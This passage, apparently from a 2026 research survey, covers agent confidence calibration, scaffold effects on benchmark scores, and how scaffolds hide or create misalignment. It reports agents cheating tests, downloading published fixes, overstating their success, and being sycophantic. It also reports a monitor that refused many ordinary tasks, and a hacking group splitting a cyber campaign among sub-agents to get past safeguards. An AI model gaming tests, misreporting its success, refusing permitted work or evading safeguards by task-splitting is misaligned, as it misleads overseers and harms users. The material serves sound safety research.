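| Source of the confidence figure | SimpleQA | GPQA | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's stated confidence | 12.1 / 0.655 | 45.4 / 0.593 | 65.6 / 0.614 |
| Text probabilities at the last step | 10.1 / 0.699 | 42.4 / 0.614 | 68.6 / 0.604 |
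| The same, after temperature scaling | 7.1 / 0.698 | 13.9 / 0.610 | 43.6 / 0.628 |
| HTC | 6.8 / 0.752 | 10.2 / 0.706 | 3.1 / 0.644 |

The drop in calibration error from 65.6 to 3.1 points on HLE is the most striking result, but AUROC hardly changed there. HTC probably achieved most of the drop by lowering every confidence figure. The agents got most HLE questions wrong, and temperature scaling cannot move a confidence from above 50% to below it, so Platt scaling would have been a fairer comparison. The GPQA result is better evidence for HTC. AUROC there was 0.706 instead of 0.610, which means the earlier steps contained information that the last step lacked. Small differences in calibration error are somewhat unreliable, because another language model judged which answers were correct and agreed with human experts 90–95% of the time.

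HTC also needs the model's text probabilities, which, as Matsnev notes, many commercial providers withhold. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (2026) estimates the success of coding agents from the model's internal activations, which requires even more access.

### Training an agent to forecast its own success

A confidence figure given after the run comes too late to prevent a mistake. Hathidara instead trains the agent to state, at every step, the chance that the task will eventually succeed. The reward is 1 minus the Brier score of the stated probability, which on average is highest when the agent states the true chance, so the agent gains nothing by exaggerating.

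Hathidara trained a small Qwen model this way in ALFWorld, TextWorld (a set of text adventures) and WebShop (a simulated shop). On recorded runs, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85. In live ALFWorld tasks, the calibration error fell from 42 points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

Part of this skill amounts to counting steps. A formula that used only the step number and the length of the output had an AUROC of 0.787 in ALFWorld and 0.855 in TextWorld, higher than the trained agent's 0.681 and 0.722. The agent did better only in WebShop, by 0.850 to 0.799. Its confidence still had some predictive value after Hathidara controlled for step number and length. In live tests, the agent's confidence indicated from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but was much less reliable at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task. Its confidence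 is therefore more useful for deciding which tasks to give it than when to interrupt it.

Untrained agents' forecasts of their own success can be less predictive than the step number alone. In the ALFWorld runs of Lin and colleagues, the step number had an AUROC of 0.755 for Qwen and 0.768 for a Llama model, while the models' own forecasts had AUROCs of 0.533 and 0.293. The Llama model's AUROC was below 0.5 because it tended to be more confident in the runs that failed.

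### Passing confidence from one agent to the next

Agents that divide up a task usually pass on an answer and some evidence, but not an estimate of how likely the answer is to be right. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds this estimate with a method called MASCAL. On questions that need several searches, a planner splits the question, an "upstream" agent answers the first part, and a "downstream" agent uses the upstream agent's report to answer the whole question.

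Fan and colleagues first train the upstream agent to give correct answers and calibrated probabilities. They then freeze it and train the downstream agent on its reports, giving extra weight to the parts of the downstream agent's output that change when the upstream probability is missing, so that the agent learns to use the probability. After training, the downstream agent searched more when upstream confidence was low.

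To test whether the probability itself mattered, the researchers hid it or replaced it with a random number and left the rest of the report unchanged. The table gives the final accuracy and the Brier score of the downstream agent's own confidence.

| Upstream probability | Search, one report | Search, two reports | Logic, reviewing an answer | Maths, reviewing an answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 59.0% / 0.195 | 61.5% / 0.194 | 76.6% / 0.149 | 78.7% / 0.082 |
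| Hidden | 50.0% / 0.304 | 55.0% / 0.325 | 76.3% / 0.224 | 77.4% / 0.165 |
| Random | 49.3% / 0.306 | 54.8% / 0.358 | 73.9% / 0.247 | 73.1% / 0.262 |

Both changes made the downstream agent's confidence less reliable in all four settings. In the logic column, hiding the probability barely affected accuracy, but the Brier score rose to 0.224, worse than the 0.181 that a constant forecast of 76.3% would score. In the maths reviews, a random probability did more harm than a missing one, because the agent acted on it.

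The test shows how much these agents depend on the figure, but that dependence is partly a product of their training, so the test doesn't show that every pair of agents needs one. In the setting with one report, however, a similar system that Fan and colleagues trained only to answer correctly, and that passed on no probability, reached just 47.5%.

The researchers then tested the same agents on questions with two and three hand-offs. Accuracy fell to 38% and 20%, with Brier scores of 0.190 and 0.174. These scores are only weak evidence that calibration survived the longer chains, because a constant forecast of 20% would have scored 0.161 on the questions with three hand-offs. On those questions, the agents could still rank their answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.76, and their confidence was much better than that of the system trained only for correct answers, which had a Brier score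 of 0.674.

An integrator who replaces the upstream model can make the downstream agent less accurate and less well calibrated, even without changing that agent.

### Why agents claim too much

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate their chance of success before, during and after a task. The agents were overconfident in all the results, and some that succeeded 22% of the time predicted 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, although the difference was not always significant. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs gave the best calibration. One possible explanation is that a model reading a finished solution tends to accept its reasoning unless the prompt tells it to look for faults.

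Overconfidence also grows during a run. The next table shows, in percentage points, how far the average forecast of success exceeded the actual success rate in the tests by Lin and colleagues. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require facts from several documents.

| Model and task | Early steps | Late steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | −9.6 | +28.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | +24.5 | +60.8 |
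| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | −11.7 | +42.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ALFWorld | +30.1 | +83.2 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest of these models, answered more HotpotQA questions correctly than Qwen2.5 but was worse calibrated, though its late figure comes from only 13 forecasts.

Part of the increase occurs because successful ALFWorld runs tend to finish early, so most runs still going near the 50-step limit are failing. An agent that doesn't lower its forecast as the steps run out becomes more overconfident even if nothing else changes.

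Zhang and colleagues propose early errors as another cause. If an agent picks the wrong tool at the start, its later steps may follow sensibly from a false premise and so look reliable. The ALFWorld results fit this account. The first error came about a third of the way through Qwen's runs and a fifth of the way through Llama's, and confidence in the mistaken action was over 84% for both models. In about six in ten of the runs with an error, the agent later got back to where it had been before the error, but at most one in ten succeeded. By the time the agents recovered, they had usually used too many of their steps.

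Training may also contribute. Lin and colleagues cite earlier evidence that training on human preferences can make stated confidence less reliable. In Hathidara's experiments, training made the model's word choices much less random, and in TextWorld and WebShop they then became more certain on the steps that ended in failure. None of these studies measures how much each cause contributes.

### Scoring the decision to accept or reject

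People usually use a confidence figure to make a decision, such as whether to accept the agent's answer or send it to a person. In 1957 C. K. Chow proposed scoring systems by the penalties that result from that decision. Suppose the penalty is 1 for accepting a wrong answer and γ for sending any answer to review. The best rule is to accept an answer when its chance of error is at most γ. If γ is 0.3, the system should accept answers with at least 70% confidence.

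An agent that claims 77% confidence on every task but succeeds on only 22% would pass this test every time, with an average loss of 0.78 per task. If it had reported 22%, every answer would have gone to review, with a loss of 0.30 per task. AUROC is the same in both cases because it depends only on ranking. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUASn*, make the same objection to the area under the risk–coverage curve, a popular measure that plots the error rate among accepted answers against the share accepted.

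The cost of review often isn't known in advance, so Estienne and colleagues average over the possible values of γ. If every value from 0 to 1 has equal weight, their formula for open-ended answers gives a penalty of (1 − c)² for a right answer with confidence c, and 1 + c² for a wrong one. The average penalty across all answers is the error rate plus the Brier score. Another version gives more weight to low review costs and so penalises confident mistakes more heavily. They recommend it where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences.

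By this standard, the figures from MASCAL are more useful for withholding answers than for correcting them. When Fan and colleagues kept only the most confident 20% of answers, accuracy was between 86% and 97%, depending on the task. Sending the one-report system's least confident 20% of answers back for another search raised overall accuracy by only 0.74 points.

A fixed review cost is too simple for an agent in the middle of a task. Opening the wrong file is easy to undo, but sending an email to the wrong person isn't, even if both actions have the same chance of being wrong. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating the advantage of intervening:

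advantage = expected value if someone intervenes now − expected value if the agent continues

An alarm at step 45 of 50 may be accurate and still have little value, because the agent has too few steps left to recover. Researchers don't yet have a standard way to estimate that value, so for now an integrator may do better to require approval before any action that can't be undone, whatever confidence the agent reports.

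### Where to calibrate

Calibrating the confidence figure for the final result comes first, because the user relies on that result and the probability that it is correct can't be calculated from step-level figures alone. Intermediate figures also need calibration wherever a person or another agent acts on them. If someone uses a figure to decide whether to stop the agent, it should predict the final outcome given the work so far. A figure passed along with an answer should predict whether that answer is right.

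Each of these points needs its own test. When Lin and colleagues fitted one correction to all steps of the Qwen HotpotQA runs, the overall calibration error fell from 12.5 to 2.8 points, but the overconfidence at late steps hardly changed. The early and late errors had partly cancelled in the overall figure, as errors from different question sources can.

An integrator can test forecasts of the final outcome by comparing every forecast made during a run with that run's result, without judging individual steps. Checking a hand-off takes more work because someone has to establish whether the intermediate answer was right. The late steps of long tasks are the hardest to calibrate because few runs reach them, so an integrator may have to group neighbouring steps and collect many more runs before it can trust the figures there.

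## How far does the scaffold change a capability score?

Researchers have tested AI agents on programming, web and office tasks by running several models in several complete scaffolds, which none of the forecasting tests did. They usually measure capability as the share of tasks an agent completes. Changing only the scaffold has moved that share by nearly 50 percentage points in some comparisons and by no detectable amount in others. Among mature scaffolds with ample budgets, the average difference is usually a few points, although an individual model can gain or lose much more in a particular scaffold.

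### What a scaffold decides during a test

An agent works in a loop in which the scaffold sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out any action the model requests, and adds the result to the next prompt. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of the source code of coding agents, notes that design choices in this loop shape what input the model gets, what it can do, and how its errors spread or get corrected. Each choice can change whether the same model passes or fails a task.

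The instructions a model sees can also affect its score. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real software problems and grades each repair with the software project's own tests. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page on how the research group runs the benchmark, explains that its prompt tells the model not to modify those tests because it might otherwise rename a function as part of a sensible repair, and the tests would then fail. Instructions can also conflict. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, describe a web research benchmark that tells agents to return a blank if they can't find the answer, while the scaffold told them to return some text and set a separate field to "false". Some models returned an explanation, which counted as a wrong answer.

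Tools can let an agent look up the answer instead of working it out. In *What Does a Harness Buy?* ("harness" is another word for scaffold), Liu and Han (2026) initially let agents use the web. In 71% of those trials with DeepSeek and Qwen models, the agent downloaded the published fix from GitHub. Liu and Han discarded the runs and blocked the network.

The scaffold must also parse the model's output to find the action it contains. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested a model that solves 52.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the OpenHands scaffold. It solved only 8.4% in OpenCode, whose parser could not read most of the model's tool requests.

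Rules for retrying and stopping can end a promising run. OpenHands stops an agent that repeats the same failing action. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which the model Kimi K3 had finished designing a repair but sent the same malformed edit four times. OpenHands ended the run before the agent had written any code, while the same design passed in two other scaffolds. Pi, another scaffold, sets no default time limit on commands, and 34 runs hung on a command that never finished.

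Even the wording of the final answer can affect the score. *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to choose a restaurant from conflicting records and name the files that settled the choice. Agents picked the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 attempts failed only because the agent didn't name the files. With GPT-6.1 Sol as the model, eight of nine attempts failed for that reason in Codex, compared with one of nine in OpenClaw.

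### Large differences with the same model

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tested nine models, including GPT-5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025, on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. On two of the benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues compared a task-specific scaffold with a general-purpose one. The task-specific scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published research, and in 11 of 12 on a smaller version of SWE-bench Verified.

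*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites leaderboard results with some large drops. On the programming tasks, the general scaffold lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from 68% to 34%, GPT-5's from 46% to 12%, and o4-mini's by nearly 48 points. Technical faults may explain part of such drops. In three other comparisons of agents and benchmarks, Kapoor and colleagues found obstacles such as crashing browsers or missing files in about 40% of failed tasks. They also found, and excluded, a customer-service scaffold whose example prompts contained test questions.

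Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reanalysed the leaderboard after it had grown to 18 models. After adjusting for cost and benchmark, they found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in performance than models did. In the strongest cases, a specialised scaffold reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Adjusting for cost probably understates the models' share of the variation in performance, because model prices account for much of the variation in cost. Most of the comparisons also use the same general-purpose scaffold as a baseline, and a weak baseline would exaggerate the benefit of the other scaffolds.

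The choice of baseline also changes the measured effect of the scaffold on SWE-bench Pro, a harder programming benchmark. Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, scored 45.9% in the benchmark's standard scaffold and 55.4% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent. Zhang and colleagues, who took both figures from a software vendor's leaderboard, point out that six leading models in the standard scaffold scored within 4.9 points of each other, about half the gap between the two scaffolds. However, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* reports 51.4% for the same model in Terminus-2, a scaffold that provides little more than a command line. With that baseline, Claude Code's advantage shrinks from 9.5 points to 4.

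*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) reports a more controlled experiment on GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, calculation and reading files. Starace ran Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in each of three scaffolds. The first, ReAct, alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divides the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third writes a complete plan before starting.

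On the harder questions, Opus 4.7 scored 56% in ReAct and 84% with the planner, actor and rater, while GPT-5.5's scores differed by only 6 points across scaffolds. Opus's 28-point gap excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in Anthropic's interface. Counting them as wrong reduces the gap to 14 points. The fault occurred when agents fetched web pages, so excluding those attempts may also have removed some of the hardest questions from the planning scaffolds' scores. ReAct also had a browser instead of a search tool, and no text editor. The gap therefore doesn't measure how much planning alone helped. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds, but the Claude models' results on the harder questions did not support this.

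### Small differences in accuracy, large ones in cost

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, at which the model succeeds half the time. In February 2026 it compared two of its own scaffolds, ReAct and Triframe, with the model companies' coding agents. Triframe generates several possible actions and rates them before carrying one out. METR found no significant difference between ReAct and Claude Code for Opus 4.5, or between Triframe and Codex for GPT-5. When it repeatedly resampled its results, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

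METR had wondered whether Claude Code needed a larger budget of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, but quadrupling the budget barely changed the estimate. A more likely explanation is that companies design these scaffolds for people who check in on the work, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to reply.

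*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, also found small differences in accuracy. The study ran two models from the first half of 2026, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5, on 50 programming and system tasks.

| Scaffold | Qwen: tasks solved | MiniMax: tasks solved | Qwen: tokens per solved task | MiniMax: tokens per solved task |
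|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 38% | 28,142 | 36,950 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 46% | 841,201 | 843,286 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 46% | 1,147,740 | 1,546,977 |

OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, although the accuracy gap was at most 8 points. Part of the token difference may come from how the scaffolds count tokens, as Vats and Golev acknowledge. Goose's totals work out to under 800 tokens per turn, which is very low for an agent that resends its growing history each time. The accuracy results are also imprecise. For MiniMax, the confidence interval for Goose's disadvantage against OpenCode runs from 0 to 18 points.

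Liu and Han asked whether changing the scaffold alters results more than running the same test again. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, which offers only a command line. On 45 hard tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a typical rerun and a typical change of scaffold each changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, while a change of model changed 26%.

Liu and Han tested seven models, including Claude Opus 5.5, one of the strongest available in late 2026. It solved 36, 37 and 36 of the hard tasks in three runs with Claude Code, 37 with mini-SWE-agent and 38 with OpenCode. They could also test costs for most of the models. The most expensive scaffold cost less than 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5, but three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash.

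### Why the studies disagree

METR found no benefit from running GPT-5 in Codex rather than Triframe, while the Center for AI Safety reports that GPT models score higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, with gaps from 4% for GPT-5.4 to 25% for GPT-5. The two comparisons used different tasks and different baselines. METR had developed Triframe for models that reason at length, whereas Terminus-2 gives models only a command line.

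Whether a scaffold changes a score can depend on the budget. *Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, August 2026) compared two ways of managing an agent's history on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The first kept every message and stopped when the context window, the amount of text the model can read at once, was full. The second shortened older tool results as the window filled. It also warned the model about repeated failures and prevented some command errors, so the shortening may not account for all of its advantage. Both used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a small model that Lewis ran locally.

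| Context window | Solved with full history | Solved with shortened history and safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The second method solved 29 more tasks with the smallest window, but the advantage disappeared with the largest because almost no run filled it. Three other small models also improved with the smallest window. Scaffolds for leading models now allow up to a million tokens, so the method would probably help those models only on very long tasks.

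The scaffold's effect also depends on the type of task. Liu and Han found that, with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks but by less than 2 on the rest of the benchmark. Li and colleagues tested five models on three benchmarks, and for four of the models the best scaffold changed between benchmarks.

Tuning can produce larger differences than either. Liu and Han cite a study in which one scaffold scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one. Such scores reflect how well researchers connected the scaffold to the benchmark as much as how good the scaffold is.

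Researchers also choose how much the models and scaffolds vary. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 in a deliberately bare scaffold and two fuller ones, and found that the scaffold caused 7.8 times as much variance as the model. But they had chosen those models for their similar scores on a public leaderboard. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) compared a wider range of models, from GPT-5 nano to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that the model had the larger effect. Estimated model effects spanned 0.451 on the score scale, while scaffold effects spanned 0.087.

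A model trained with one scaffold may be less effective in others. Thangarajah and colleagues tested models that developers had trained further on recorded agent runs. One scored 49.7% in OpenHands, where its training runs came from, but 20.4% in mini-SWE-agent. The researchers attribute such drops to the extra training because the original models varied by fewer points. But one original model, Qwen3-32B, varied more in relative terms, from 29.0% to 8.0%. The further-trained models also beat the originals in nearly every unfamiliar scaffold, so much of what they had learned carried over.

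Companies such as Anthropic can train a model in their own scaffold, and Gundlach and colleagues suspect this contributes to Claude's strong results in Claude Code. Later evidence is mixed. Li and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 did best in Claude Code on two of three benchmarks, while GPT-6 Astra never did best in OpenAI's Codex.

### Why a ranking can flip

If every scaffold helped all models equally, scores would change but rankings wouldn't. Rankings flip when a scaffold suits one model better than another, which statisticians call an interaction. The score of model m in scaffold s can be written as

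score = μ + aₘ + bₛ + cₘₛ,

where μ is the overall average, aₘ the model's effect, bₛ the scaffold's effect, and cₘₛ the extra effect of that pairing. The gap between models 1 and 2 in the same scaffold is

(a₁ − a₂) + (c₁ₛ − c₂ₛ).

When two models are compared on the same scaffold, the scaffold's general effect cancels out. Their ranking flips if the effects specific to each pairing of model and scaffold favour the weaker model by more than the average gap between the two models, which happens easily when that gap is small.

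Li and colleagues give an example from Terminal-Bench 4, a set of hard command-line tasks. The table shows how many of 63 tasks each model solved.

| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 36 | 31 | Claude, by 5 |
| openJiuwen | 26 | 34 | GPT, by 8 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 22 | 33 | GPT, by 11 |
| Pi | 19 | 38 | GPT, by 19 |

Averaged across scaffolds, GPT-6 Astra solved 8.25 more tasks than Claude. In OpenHands, the effects of pairing each model with that scaffold favoured Claude by 13.25 tasks, which put it 5 ahead. A lead of 5 could easily be chance in a single run of 63 tasks. The gap between the models changed by 24 tasks, or 38 percentage points, between OpenHands and Pi. That change is less likely to be chance because it is about three times its standard error.

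Differences in how the models work may explain part of this. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands in Pi, which protects it from the lack of a default limit. Kimi K3 often sends malformed tool requests, and it scored highest on all three benchmarks in openJiuwen, which catches more of these errors.

Other tests from November 2026 found similar interactions. In *SciWorkBench* (2026), Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 36.5 on biology tasks in Codex and 21.2 in Claude Code, whereas Kimi K3 did better in Claude Code. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) had AI agents build scaffolds for other models. A scaffold built by Opus 5.5 roughly tripled MiniMax M3's score compared with Claude Code but lowered the scores of GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, although each model attempted only five tasks. *OfficePrism* (2026) found that a model's score on office tasks varied by 3.5 to 15.4 points across five scaffolds.

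The largest of these late-2026 tests is ShellBench, with 53,100 runs of 12 models on everyday tasks such as planning trips and checking bills. Average scores ranged from 42.9% to 45.2% across the five scaffolds, but from 18.8% to 62.5% across the models. Even so, GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 in the Pi scaffold, 65.3% to 61.0%, and lost to it in Claude Code, 55.4% to 63.0%. Claude Code had the lowest average of the five scaffolds, but five of the 12 models got their best scores in it, including Kimi K3.1 Pro and both DeepSeek models. An integrator who relied on the averages would have chosen the wrong scaffold for any of those five models.

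## Can a scaffold hide misalignment or create it?

Changing the scaffold, the software around a model, can alter how an agent behaves as well as how many tasks it completes. The scaffold can block a harmful action that the model proposes, or lead a usually careful model to take one. It can also alter a safety test in ways that change the score but have little to do with harm. These three effects are easy to confuse because each changes the safety score while the model's weights stay the same.

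Suppose the hospital tool can also order lab tests.

| Case | Model on its own | Assembled system | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden misalignment | Misbehaves | Behaves well | The model often orders tests nobody requested, but the scaffold cancels the orders |
| Created misalignment | Behaves well | Misbehaves | The scaffold splits up the work, and the call that orders a blood test never sees that the patient declined it |
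| Apparent misalignment | Behaves well | Behaves as well as before but scores worse | The scaffold drops part of a test question, and the grader counts the muddled answers as unsafe |

A model always needs some prompt, so "on its own" here means a single call that contains the whole task and little else. When a scaffold creates misalignment, the misaligned behavior is still the model's response to inputs that the scaffold supplies. A test of the model on its own may never include those inputs.

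### Filters and selection

The simplest way for a scaffold to hide a model's bad tendency is to check outputs before they take effect. If a model proposes a harmful action in 10% of runs and a checker catches 95% of those, only 0.5% of runs end in harm. A tester who tries the system 300 times has a 22% chance of seeing no harm at all. An integrator who uses the same model without the checker will see harm 20 times as often.

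Selecting among several answers can have the same effect. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer 10% of the time, and the scaffold asks for five answers and picks a harmless one whenever there is one. If the failures are independent, all five answers are harmful only once in 100,000 questions. But if the model always fails on the same 10% of questions, selection leaves the rate at 10%.

Selection can also make a tendency worse. Suppose a coding agent cheats in 5% of its attempts by writing code that passes the tests without solving the task, and the scaffold keeps whichever of five attempts scores highest. If cheating always gets the top score, the scaffold will deliver a cheating attempt 23% of the time.

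A real checker can make an agent much less likely to do harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on 300 tasks with harmless instructions but some danger along the way, such as a phishing page or a document containing passwords. An agent failed a task if it did harm in any of three runs. EvoCUA-8B, a small open model, failed 94% of the tasks on its own and 16% with MirrorGuard, a monitor that watches each step and rewrites the agent's reasoning when it detects a risk.

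Part of that improvement came from refusing too much. The agent with MirrorGuard refused 17 of 36 ordinary tasks. An integrator would have a strong commercial reason to loosen or remove such a monitor, and the model's original behaviour would then return.

### Searching for safer scaffolds

A computer can also search for scaffolds that raise a safety score. *AgentBreeder* (Rosser and Foerster, 2025) started with seven hand-designed scaffolds, such as one in which copies of a model debate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then wrote ten new scaffolds in each of 20 generations by altering an earlier one or combining two. The search favoured scaffolds with the best trade-offs between ability and safety. The safety test used harmful requests written to get past a model's safeguards, and a language model judged the replies.

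Rosser and Foerster report an average safety improvement of 79.4% over three runs of the search, relative to the best starting scaffold, which scored 40.8%. The improvement varied widely between runs. The scaffolds they selected scored 86.0%, 84.4% and 49.2%, which are relative gains of about 111%, 107% and 21%. The last gain is only 8.4 points, and the confidence intervals overlap.

The two scaffolds with large safety gains did worse on other tests. The one that scored 86.0% for safety scored 62.0 on a reading test, lower than six of the seven starting scaffolds. The one that scored 84.4% gave helpful answers to 76% of a separate set of ordinary questions, compared with 85–87% for the starting scaffolds. Another scaffold scored 95.2% for safety but only 49.6% for helpfulness. Rosser and Foerster excluded it from the headline result because they found that such scaffolds could raise their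 safety scores by giving a stock refusal to any question outside their domain.

They also ran the search in reverse, rewarding unsafe replies along with reading ability. The best scaffold this search found gave unsafe replies to 81.6% of the requests, compared with 76.8% for the plainest starting scaffold, which only asks the model to reason step by step. They conclude that scaffolding may be more likely to weaken a model's safeguards than to strengthen them, but each figure has a margin of error of 4.8 points, so this comparison only weakly supports that conclusion.

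The scores may also be less stable than those margins suggest. One starting scaffold, which assigns roles to copies of the model, scored 18% for safety in the first experiment but gave unsafe replies to 46% of requests in the reverse experiment, which implies a safety score of about 54%.

Even so, the gains of more than 40 points are too large to dismiss, and the search never retrained the model that answered the questions. A later method, *MaMa* (2026), also designs agent systems automatically and uses an AI adversary to look for attacks on them.

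### How splitting a task can create harm

Many scaffolds divide a job between a planner and one or more workers. A worker that receives only the instructions "open the attachment" and "run the script" may not detect that the whole job is dangerous. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes a hacking group that exploited this by dividing a cyber campaign among sub-agents to get past safeguards.

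The same problem occurs in the desktop tasks, where the user isn't malicious. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caused harm on 73.0% of these tasks when it worked alone, and on 92.7% as the worker in CoAct-1, a scaffold in which GPT-5 did the planning. The figure was still about 91% when Sonnet filled both roles, so GPT-5's planning was not the main cause of the increase. CoAct-1 allowed up to 25 steps, compared with 15 for Sonnet alone, which may explain some of the increase.

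A second test avoids that difficulty. Ding and colleagues chose 43 tasks that Sonnet had always refused on its own but never inside CoAct-1. They then gave Sonnet, working alone, either the original instruction or the planner's full list of subtasks.

| What Sonnet received | Tasks on which it did harm |
|---|---|
| Original instruction | 27.9% |
| List of subtasks | 79.1% |
| An instruction that Sonnet reconstructed from the subtasks | 86.1% |

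In one case, Sonnet recognised an email as phishing when given the original instruction, but downloaded and ran the attached script when given the subtasks. The third row suggests that the warning signs were already missing from the subtasks, since asking Sonnet to work out the user's aim did not bring them back. The 51-point gap doesn't apply to tasks in general, because the researchers picked tasks on which the scaffold failed. It is still good evidence of the mechanism, since the model and its tools stayed the same while the wording changed.

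The planner sees the whole job, so it has a better chance of noticing the danger. As planner, GPT-5 refused 5 of 80 tasks when it had to write subtasks of at most two steps, and 15 when it handed over the whole job at once. A larger subtask forces the planner to describe a plan such as logging in to a bank and transferring money, whereas a small one might only be to type a username. But 15 of 80 is few, so larger subtasks are only a partial remedy.

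Nobody in these tests asked for harm, and no component needed a harmful goal for the system to be misaligned.

### When the scaffold changes the test

Some changes in a safety score come from the test itself. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, ran six models from early 2026 on four sets of questions:

- BBQ asks questions that invite stereotyped answers.
- TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions.
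- A combination of XSTest and OR-Bench checks whether a model refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.
- The sycophancy questions check whether a model agrees with a user just to please them.

Each model answered through a direct call and through three scaffolds. The first was ReAct, with only a few simple tools. In the critic scaffold, a second copy of the model reviewed the answer for problems, and the first copy could then revise it. In map-reduce, the model split the question into sub-questions, answered each in a separate call, and combined the results in a final call. Gringras registered the main hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data, and scored 60,112 runs.

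The table gives the share of safe answers with a direct call, followed by the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, sycophancy only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 | −16.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
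| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | No valid data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points, or one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions. The other two scaffolds stayed within 2 points of a direct call on average, the margin Gringras had set in advance for equivalence. The ReAct result is weak evidence about agents with powerful tools, because the scaffold's only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt, and the model used a tool in only a quarter of the runs.

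The averages also hide changes in opposite directions, just as a good overall calibration score can hide errors in separate groups. Map-reduce barely changed sycophancy on average, but Opus's rate of independent answers fell by 16.8 points and Llama's rose by 18.8. An integrator could not tell from the average how map-reduce affected either model.

#### The missing answer options

Three of the four sets use multiple-choice questions, and map-reduce usually dropped the choices when it split a question. Suppose a passage mentions a grandfather and a grandson, and the question asks which of them struggled with a phone. The right choice is "can't be determined". A worker given only "Who struggled with the phone?" doesn't have that choice and may guess. The final call receives the original question and all its choices, but it also receives the worker's guess.

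Gringras traced the answer choices through 150 map-reduce runs. Not every question had choices, so they appeared in only 75 of the inputs to the splitting step. They reached none of the 150 first workers, 3 of the 148 second workers and 5 of the 125 third workers.

Another test put the answer choices back into every worker's prompt, with a note to consider them. It used 100 questions each from BBQ and TruthfulQA.

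| Model | Safe answers out of 200, direct | Map-reduce | Map-reduce with choices restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and restoring the choices recovered 103 of them (60%). The missing choices probably account for much of the loss on these two sets, though the added note may have helped too. The remaining loss could come from missing context or poorer reasoning. Gringras did not run this test on the sycophancy questions, so the results cannot explain why Opus and Llama moved in opposite directions there.

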